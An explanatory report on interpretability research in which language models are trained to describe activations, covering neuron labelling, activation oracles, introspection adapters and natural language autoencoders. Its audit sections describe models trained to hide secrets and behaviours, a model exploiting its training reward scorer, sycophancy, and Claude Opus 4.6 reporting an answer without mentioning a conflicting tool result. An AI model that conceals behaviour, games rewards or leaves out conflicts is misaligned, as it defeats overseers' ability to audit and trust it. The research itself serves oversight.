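# Using Language Models to Read Their Own Activations

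## What an activation is, and why people cannot label them all

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, and it computes each piece using long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these lists, but there are hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word, with no labels to explain them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what such numbers mean. One of its newer proposals is to train a language model, often a copy of the one being studied, to take an activation as input and write sentences about what it contains. Researchers disagree about how well this works, but if it does, an auditor could learn things about a model that its output does not show, such as whether it had detected that it was being tested.

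### From text to activations

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers still use because it runs on almost anything, has 12 layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each one. Every layer then does two things to each vector. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on one token at a time with thousands of small units called neurons, and each neuron fires more or less strongly depending on the vector it receives. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds the result:

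vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token, an intermediate result of this calculation.

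*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) traces one piece of information through GPT-2 small. The test sentences name two people, then repeat one of the names as the giver of an object, and the model has to supply the other name as the recipient. Munigety ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the prediction changed to match. In early layers, copying affected the prediction at the name's token, but by the last two layers it did so at the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. A few attention heads had moved the name between these positions, and copying the output of just one of them was enough to shift the prediction fully to that of the other run.

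So the vector at the end of that sentence holds a name, along with whatever else the model needs there, such as the fact that a name is due and that the text is in English. In the usual picture, each such fact corresponds to a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and the activation is a weighted sum, h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction of length 1 and each a measures how strongly that fact is present. The dot product of h with d₁ gives a₁ exactly if all the directions are perpendicular. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in this space have a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036, so with twenty other facts present at strength 1, the reading of a₁ is off by roughly 0.16, which a network can tolerate.

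The drawback is that single neurons may be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and holds that most neurons in modern models are readable.

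### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, takes the least compute of any way to get information from an activation. A researcher collects activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fits weights w and an offset b so that, for an activation h, w·h + b is positive when the property is present. Once trained, the probe takes almost no compute to run. But someone must first think of the property and find labelled examples of it. A probe can also pick up on a correlation that the network never uses, a known failure that Munigety lists.

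Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require such a list of properties. An SAE is a small second network that expands an activation into a much longer vector of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that are not. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. The SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had as many as 131,000 features for a single layer, with fewer than 60 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated randomly chosen SAE features 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability, a middling score but higher than the 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. SAEs may not be necessary, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*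 (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. Neither features nor neurons come with labels, so someone still has to examine each one and work out what it represents.

Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the residual stream while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented a desktop tool for doing this with SAE features. Earlier work that Munigety reviews removed safety behaviour from chat models by suppressing a single direction. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne got useful effects in a narrow range of steering strengths and gibberish above that range. Steering matters for the rest of this report because it provides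 causal evidence. If adding the "French" direction makes the model switch to French, then the direction affects the output language and doesn't just correlate with French text.

### The labelling bottleneck

Describing every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that is small by present standards, would take one person close to 14 years of full-time work. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers, 458,752 in all, and that one of the researchers spent six hours describing 100 of them, or 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, the whole model would take about 27,500 hours.

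Neurons in this model can fire negatively as well as positively, and the two ends often need separate descriptions. For example, one neuron fires positively on mentions of the east and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest. The researcher described only one end of each neuron, so describing both would take closer to 28 years. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), crowdworkers needed about 30 seconds to summarize in one sentence the image regions that activate a neuron in a vision model. At that pace, describing one end of each Llama neuron would still take 3,800 hours. A million SAE features at 3.6 minutes each would take 60,000 hours. The next model has different neurons, so the work would have to be done again.

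### GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to replace human labelers with GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. GPT-4 wrote a label for every neuron in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-2 processes 50,000 pieces of text, and the researchers keep the 20 that activate a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 receives some of these excerpts, with the neuron's firing strength marked at each token, and writes a short explanation, something like "words about deadlines". A fresh copy of GPT-4 then receives the explanation and a piece of text without the firing strengths, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true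 values, so a label that allows perfect predictions scores 1 and a useless label scores about 0.

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and most of the labels were bad. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had labels scoring 0.8 or more, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger target models, which is a problem for a method meant to keep up with AI progress. Human contractors wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

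Part of the problem was the neurons themselves. When the team searched one layer for arbitrary directions that GPT-4 could explain well, the average score there rose from 0.147 to 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) also found problems with the labels. It applied a stricter test, whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that fit its label, and found high error rates even among labels with good scores. Intervening on the neurons had little of the effect that the labels suggested.

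Researchers have since improved both the units being labelled and the models that label them. Paulo and colleagues applied the method to SAE features and replaced the simulation with cheaper tests. In one, called detection, a language model sees the label and a set of sentences and says which of them activate the feature. Writing a million labels with their method costs about $200. Checking labels costs more than writing them: *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to label 540 features, $45 of it on scoring. Choi and colleagues trained a small model to describe neurons, had it make 25 attempts at each, and kept the best. Describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B cost about $21,000, less than five cents a neuron. The model's descriptions scored 0.61, against 0.55 for the human expert's, but the simulator that scored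 them had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which favoured the model a little. With an ordinary simulator, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34.

The latest methods let the labeller experiment. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of AI agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and revise each label by checking it against the neuron's firing. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to extract SAE features and another to repeatedly propose, test and refine hypotheses.

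It is unclear whether agents write better labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked 50 labels from Delphi, the standard open-source labelling library, by hand and rejected 19. They then built an agent that could test its guesses and steer the model, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human experts with similar tools averaged 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description. Their examples suggest that the scoring may be as much to blame as messy features. One expert noted that a feature fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "so far", scored 97.5%.

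The scoring may be at fault as much as the features. Another expert worked out that a feature predicts a next word related to applications, but this explanation scored only 55%. Delphi's explanation described the input instead, and it scored 85.5% even though the researchers considered it wrong.

### From examples to the activation itself

In all of this work, the labeller never receives an activation. GPT-4 saw pieces of text marked with one neuron's firing strengths, and its label was a claim about that neuron across many texts. The labels form a dictionary, so to interpret what a model represents at one moment, a researcher has to look up the entries active at that moment and guess what they mean together. This method misses anything without an entry.

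The present proposal puts the vector itself into the reader, the model that writes the explanation. A transformer's first layer expects one vector per token, but that vector doesn't have to come from the lookup table. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write a prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. They replace the placeholder's vector with a rescaled activation from the target model (the model under study), and the reader then writes the description. A copy of the target already uses vectors of the right length, but in their setup an untrained copy produced nonsense because it had never received a vector from the middle of the network as input. Training can teach it to answer questions about activations, as with activation oracles, or to write descriptions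 from which a second model can rebuild the activation, as with natural language autoencoders.

The output is a claim about the activation at one layer and one token. A 1,000-token conversation produces 32,000 activations in a 32-layer model, and no one could label them all in advance.

### What an explanation can be true of

Suppose a reader labels an activation "the end of a sentence". The label may be true of the input text, which has a full stop at that point. It may also be true of the activation, if the vector carries the information that a sentence has ended, and of the computation, if later layers use that information. OpenAI raised this problem about its own labels. The label "full stops" would fit a neuron that fires on full stops whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

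Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test of Claude Opus 4.6 that shows how the three differ. A user gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

- The input text contains the tool's result, 492. The number 491 comes from the model's own arithmetic.
- The activations carry both. SAE features for a number ending in 92 are active at the tool's output, and features for one ending in 91 are active from the time the model processes the question.
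- The answer depends mainly on 491. The team traced the causal effect of individual features on the output and found that the model drew more strongly on its earlier result than on the tool's.

An explanation that mentions only 492 is therefore true of the text and of some of the activations, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the answer came from. A reader could also have guessed it from the text, without extracting anything from the vector.

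How much a model uses the information in an activation is usually a matter of degree. Munigety found SAE features in GPT-2 small that fired strongly for particular names. Switching one off weakened the model's preference for the right name, so the model does use them. But with fifteen of them off at once, it still chose correctly on 98% of the test sentences. The activation therefore encodes the name, but the model does not need any one of these features to get the name right.

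### The proposal and the objections to it

The proposal is to train language models to describe single activations in plain sentences, so that people can ask what a model represents at a given moment without first choosing categories or labelling a dictionary of parts. It faces objections about faithfulness, verification and circularity. First, a model trained this way, called a reader, can write a fluent description that suits the text but is false of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their own readers make false claims at a substantial rate, even about the input. Second, nobody has a record of what an activation contains to check descriptions against, and an indirect score can mislead. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a reader whose statements were 99.3% implausible, although the activations rebuilt from them were nearly as accurate as those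 rebuilt from a plausible reader's statements. Third, the reader is itself a language model whose activations people cannot read, and a reader copied from the target model may share the flaws that an auditor is looking for.

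## The view that models can be taught to answer questions about activations

A language model's later layers use the activations from its earlier layers to produce every token, so in a sense the model can already read them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to expect that models can learn to put such information into words. On this view, researchers only need to train a copy of the model on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know, varying the questions enough that it can handle new ones.

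Asking questions is also convenient for the people who would use such a reader. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents its user as a teenager would otherwise have to collect labelled examples and train a probe. Anthropic hopes that a reader can serve as a probe "on demand", given only a sentence describing the property. The last argument for this view is that readers keep improving as their training data grows and becomes more varied.

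### Untrained readers

Two methods from early 2024 explain activations without training a model to do so. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a model's own ability to write text to explain its hidden vectors. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general method. The researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt, pastes it into a run on another, such as a request for a description, and lets the model generate text. The two runs can also use different models and layers. Some older methods are special cases of this one, including the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network directly into a predicted token.

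Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that activation vectors are unfamiliar input to a model that has not been trained to read them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes fine-tuning the model as the remedy but expresses doubt about how far the learned skill generalises.

### LatentQA

With no true descriptions of activations to train on, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, gave the target model a known property and then asked about it. One training example might come about like this:

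1. An outside language model writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the target model receives before the user's message. Suppose it is "Talk like a pirate."
2. The target model processes the instruction and then a user's message, "How do I boil an egg?" The researchers record the activations at a middle layer for each token of the user's message.
3. The outside model, which has the system prompt, writes a question and its answer: "How will the assistant talk?" and "Like a pirate, with plenty of sailors' slang."
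4. The reader, a copy of the target model, receives a prompt with the recorded activations in its placeholder positions, followed by the question. Training changes the reader's weights to lower −log P(answer | activations, question), which makes the pirate answer more likely.

The egg question doesn't mention pirates, so the reader has to rely on what the target's attention heads carried over from the system prompt. Other training examples are easier because they include activations from the system prompt or the model's reply, where the reader only has to recover some pirate words.

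In the ICLR 2026 version of *LatentQA*, the trained reader beat probing methods at uncovering hidden system prompts and extracting relational facts. The team could also use the reader to steer the target model towards behaviours absent from the training data. Results improved with more data and larger models.

### Activation oracles

These tests stayed fairly close to the training task. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, which they later presented at ICML 2026, asked whether such readers could also answer questions quite unlike those in their training. They trained readers, which they named activation oracles, on about a million examples of three kinds:

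| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Seven yes/no classification tasks | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Reproducing nearby text | 600,000 | Can you predict the previous 10 tokens that came before this? |

Reproducing nearby text needs no labels, because the original document contains the answer. Later papers call this task the past lens when the reader reproduces preceding tokens and the future lens when it predicts following ones. The task would be trivial if the reader could see the preceding text, but it gets only a few vectors and must learn what they encode.

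The oracle's prompt states which layer the activations came from and has one placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so activations from any layer arrive at the same scale. Pan and colleagues replaced h instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters takes only about 10 hours on one H100 chip.

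The main tests used fine-tuned models that weren't used in training the oracles. One test, called Taboo, used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B that another team had fine-tuned, each to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues prompted these models with demands for the word, which the models didn't reveal, then gave the oracle the models' activations and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

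Some of that gain may depend on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 4.4% on Taboo with activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% with just the one at the start of the assistant's turn. On this test, choosing a better token raised the score about as much as adding the rest of the training mixture. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't already know the answer would have trouble knowing which token to choose.

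Two more tests involved other kinds of secret. In one, models had learned to treat the user as male or female while denying that they knew the user's gender, and the oracle identified the gender 97% of the time. In the other, models followed an instruction hidden in encoded text, and the oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier method that used internals. Prompting, which doesn't use internals, did better than both on the hidden instructions. For each test, the team wrote two versions of the question, chose the better one on separate prompts, and reported its result.

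The team also fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, dangerous extreme sports or bad medical advice. They gave each fine-tuned model and the original model the same harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. The oracle had never trained on this kind of input. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which matched a specialised method that requires tuning for each task and slightly beat agents that could only talk to the models.

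A score of 2 means the agent named the subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher scores were possible, because five of the six models behaved normally on other subjects. But the models still gave bad advice on their own subject, and an agent that noticed this could have scored 4.

In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The oracle could not answer by recovering the prompt's text, because facts such as the person's favourite food weren't in it. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The target models may not have stored the facts firmly. They answered open questions correctly over 80% of the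 time, but scored close to chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

### Whether more varied data helps

Karvonen and colleagues added the three kinds of training data one at a time and compared the results across twelve combinations of model and test. Training on all three kinds gave the best result in ten combinations and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

A comparison of two oracles, each trained on 400,000 examples, separated the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of volume. The first oracle trained only on system-prompt and yes/no questions, while 60% of the second's examples involved reproducing nearby text. The second did better on most tests despite having far fewer question-and-answer examples. An oracle trained on the full set of one million examples did better still.

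This is good evidence that more varied training data helps, at least up to a million examples, though not in every case. Claude Haiku's score on the invented people varied by no more than the margin of error across mixtures. On the three secret-keeping tests, training on the LatentQA data alone matched the best earlier methods that used model internals.

### Adapters that describe fine-tuning

An activation can only contain what a model represents while it processes a particular text. If a model misbehaves only after a rare phrase, its activations on ordinary text may not reveal the misbehaviour. Goel and colleagues therefore trained models to describe their own fine-tuning rather than their activations. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to any of the copies. With the adapter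 attached, a copy should answer questions about how its training changed it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later study of such adapters, gives the sample answer "I became more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion."

In the main experiment, each copy brought up one topic, such as the NBA, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. Another model's guesses, based on replies to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38.

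The skill was narrow, however. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on copies fine-tuned on news stories, barely above the 1.00 for copies with no adapter. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 codes right on any of the five models. The researchers suspect that working out what triggers a behaviour is harder than naming the behaviour, because the model would have to run its own trigger detector backwards.

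In an online discussion of the activation oracle paper, one of its authors thought the adapter was intuitively the better form because it doesn't require moving activations around, but couldn't find a way to unify the two approaches. Karvonen attributed the oracles' wider generalisation to data. Text is easy to collect in bulk, whereas every behaviour in an adapter's training set requires another fine-tuned model.

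One participant proposed training adapters on ordinary text too, such as by asking a model which two tokens it would predict after "She walked to". Karvonen worried that the model would just continue the phrase and never learn to examine its own state. An oracle can't take this shortcut because it receives activations without the text. The co-author agreed, but called withholding the text to make easy tasks hard a bit of a "trick" and was unsure how much more it could yield.

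Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, have since shown that adapters can generalise much further. They used larger models and more varied behaviours, and added a second stage of training that favours accurate reports over invented ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they have been trained not to disclose. An AI agent investigating these models succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the tools that read model internals, which include activation oracles.

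Shenoy and colleagues credit model size more than data, so Karvonen's explanation was incomplete. Among Qwen3 models, the rate of correct reports on new models with familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

The adapters still miss much. One target model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim behind them. It also works less well on behaviours that the original model had before any fine-tuning. Correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one such behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another.

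### Guessing from the question

A model trained to answer questions about activations can guess an answer because the question indicates what sort of answer to look for. Anthropic gives the example of a target model whose activations represent several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. A reader model trained to answer questions about nationality might infer this from those facts and attribute the conclusion to the target.

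Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the public oracles for Qwen3 on more realistic tasks and found this problem in several forms. For example, they asked about politically sensitive topics on which Chinese models give false answers. The oracle's answers were as good or better when they inserted no activations. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen and had already learned the facts in training.

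Leading questions also produced unreliable answers. When Jakkli and colleagues asked whether the target model was missing information, the oracle said yes for 78% of text segments from puzzles that lacked a key fact, but also for 59% of segments from complete puzzles. It never identified the missing fact. They then gave the target an incomplete puzzle but made it process the same words at the point of measurement as for the complete version. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

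The effect of a question's wording is clearest in a test about backtracking, where a model breaks off its reasoning to reconsider. When Jakkli and colleagues asked open questions about 2,300 such moments, about 5% of the answers were correct, specific and impossible to guess from the preceding text. When they offered four possible reasons instead, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that received only the words at that moment. The multiple-choice test had only 15 questions, so the oracle got 10 right and the other model got 7.

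Without such options, the oracles were often vague or wrong. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of answers on one set of problems as generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any piece of mathematics. Other answers were specific but made up. On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. When asked which number the model was about to produce for each of a series of sums, it answered "the number 10" every time. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the ICML 2026 version of the study, concludes that the oracles are vague by default and confidently wrong when pushed to be specific. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their oracles are not trained to express uncertainty and so will answer even when they are unsure.

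### Replies and repairs

Nanda also worked on the most detailed reply, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026). Bauer and colleagues accept that oracles are vague and invent things, but argue that poor testing makes them look worse than they are. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes/no question, so their accuracy can be no better than chance even when the probability they give to "Yes" is informative. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83, meaning that it gave a higher "Yes" score to a sycophantic example than to an ordinary one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues also found that several of their measures change with the phrasing of the question, and that accuracy changes much more than AUC.

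This only partly answers the criticism. Jakkli and colleagues already reported their sycophancy results as AUCs, which were about 0.55 at most positions and 0.60 with the model's full reply. These results came from only 20 prompts and a larger Qwen model, so the two results may reflect different tasks. A probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers scored it on its training data, which inflates the score.

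Bauer and colleagues also recommend giving the oracle more activations. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Although 2.10 is still poor, it is higher than the target model scored when it answered the same question with the full text.

One proposed remedy for invented answers is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. This raised accuracy on the secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items with an answer. The method also works only if wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it would accept an error that the oracle makes consistently, as "the number 10" may be.

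Bauer and colleagues see the training data as the longer-term problem. Many LatentQA questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, which teaches the reader to guess. They replaced these with questions based on the target model's own reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The ICML 2026 version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls these two requirements targetedness and solvability.

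Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the oracle's score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This was the largest gain from any single change. The score reached 0.435 when the team also used activations from several layers, trained on text written by the target model itself and inserted the activations more strongly. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, but found the new oracle much more pleasant to use because it is less vague and follows instructions better. It still often invents answers, and in many cases an auditor could learn as much by reading the target model's written reasoning. The team now expects NLAs to be a better starting point for oracles than training them to reproduce nearby text.

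## The view that a good explanation is one from which the activation can be rebuilt

Researchers have to get the answers to an activation oracle's training questions from something they can read, such as a system prompt or the surrounding text, however varied the questions are. The questions therefore can't cover what a model represents but isn't written down, which is often what an auditor most wants to know. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a method of that name, describes a way to score explanations without known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to produce the original vector from those words alone. If the two vectors are close, which can be checked with arithmetic alone, the description held enough information to rebuild the activation.

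An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In an SAE, the code is a small number of active features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead uses a few short paragraphs of English, which people can read directly and which aren't limited to a fixed list of features.

The other argument for NLAs is that they aren't given a question, so their explanations can't be guesses based on one. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. But an auditor can't direct an NLA, so the explanation may leave out a fact the auditor needs.

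### From vector to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

The verbalizer always gets the same prompt, in which it is "a meticulous AI researcher" who must write four or five snippets of text describing the vector between two tags. The activation is inserted there before the first layer runs, scaled to a fixed length. In the open models, that length is roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer under study, much longer than an ordinary word's vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the extra length helps the activation pass almost unchanged through the verbalizer's early layers until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes its explanation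 token by token, with some randomness, so the wording differs each time it explains the same activation.

In one example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". From the activation at the end of that line, the verbalizer described a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit. Opus did end the next line with "rabbit". The explanation also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, including "Wearing my white jacket".

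The reconstructor receives this explanation inside another fixed prompt, which introduces it as a summary of a text. It has no access to the text itself. If the activation came from layer 20, the reconstructor consists of only the first 20 layers of the model. The researchers take its vector x at the last token of the prompt and apply an affine map, which multiplies x by a learned matrix W and adds a learned vector b:

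ĥ = Wx + b

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* why the map is necessary. The vector x is the state of a model that has just processed a description, while the original activation h is the state of a model partway through some other text. The two kinds of vector lie in different regions of the same space, and the map carries one region to the other.

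### Scoring the reconstruction

Training aims to make the rebuilt vector ĥ as close as possible to h. The loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the loss depends on its direction and not its size. A loss of 0.24, say, is hard to judge without knowing how much activations differ from one another in the first place. They therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always answering with the average activation h̄:

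FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the explanations were no more useful than ignoring the input. For example, an invented model might have activations of just two numbers, with a test set of two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Both have length 1, and their average is (0.6, 0).

| Activation | Rebuilt from its explanation | Squared error | Squared error of the average |
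|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the two | | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64 = 0.625, which would be typical for a real NLA. This combined figure doesn't show the large difference between the two explanations. The same calculation gives 0.875 for the first activation alone and 0.375 for the second.

Some researchers report the cosine of the angle between the two vectors instead. When both vectors have length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cosine), the form used in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The second reconstruction in the table has a cosine of 0.8, which looks better than its FVE of 0.375 because the cosine includes the 0.6 that both activations share, while FVE excludes it.

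### The warm start

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the reconstructor can't learn anything from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off a passage of text at a random point, record the target model's activation there, and give Claude the text up to that point to summarize.

The prompt asks Claude for the four or five features of a text that would be most important to a language model predicting what comes next. Claude has to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stops, list the features in order of importance, and finish with one about the very end of the passage. For a history of Korea that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name needed completing as "Joseon Dynasty" and that the story was moving on to the next day's cabinet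 meeting. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model would represent at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and must introduce biases. They tried to limit these by using mainly ordinary documents instead of chats, so that Claude would have no assistant character to second-guess, but they didn't study the problem carefully.

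*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments that changed the warm-start summaries. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its explanations. The main stage of training removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes can't help distinguish one activation from another and uses up part of a 150-token limit. Praise of Carthage spread through the summaries disappeared a little more slowly, appearing in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

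False statements survived training much better. When Claude was told to make only false statements in its summaries, the resulting NLA had an FVE of 0.33 after its warm start, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. By the end of training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, and almost all its statements were still false. So training removes words that don't help the reconstructor, but a false statement can help if it varies regularly with the activation. The false summaries also contained some truth, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly.

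### Training the two models together

After the warm start, the verbalizer and reconstructor train together on new activations without any summaries. Each step goes as follows:

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations from the target model.
2. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each one.
3. The reconstructor produces a vector from each explanation.
4. The reconstructor's weights change so that its vectors move closer to the originals.
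5. The verbalizer's weights change so that the explanations with the best reconstructions become more likely.

Step 4 is plain regression. The explanation is the input, the original activation is the right answer, and calculus shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The same calculation can't continue back into the verbalizer, because the verbalizer chose specific words, and there is no such thing as a slightly different choice between "rabbit" and "mouse". Step 5 therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and receives a score for each. The score, or reward, for an explanation is the negative of its squared error:

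r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which compares explanations of the same activation with one another. Suppose two explanations have squared errors of 0.3 and 0.5. Their rewards are −0.3 and −0.5, which average −0.4, so training makes the first explanation more likely and the second less likely. The comparison also keeps explanations from being penalized because their activation is hard to describe. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) train the same way in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, with 256 activations per step and eight explanations of each.

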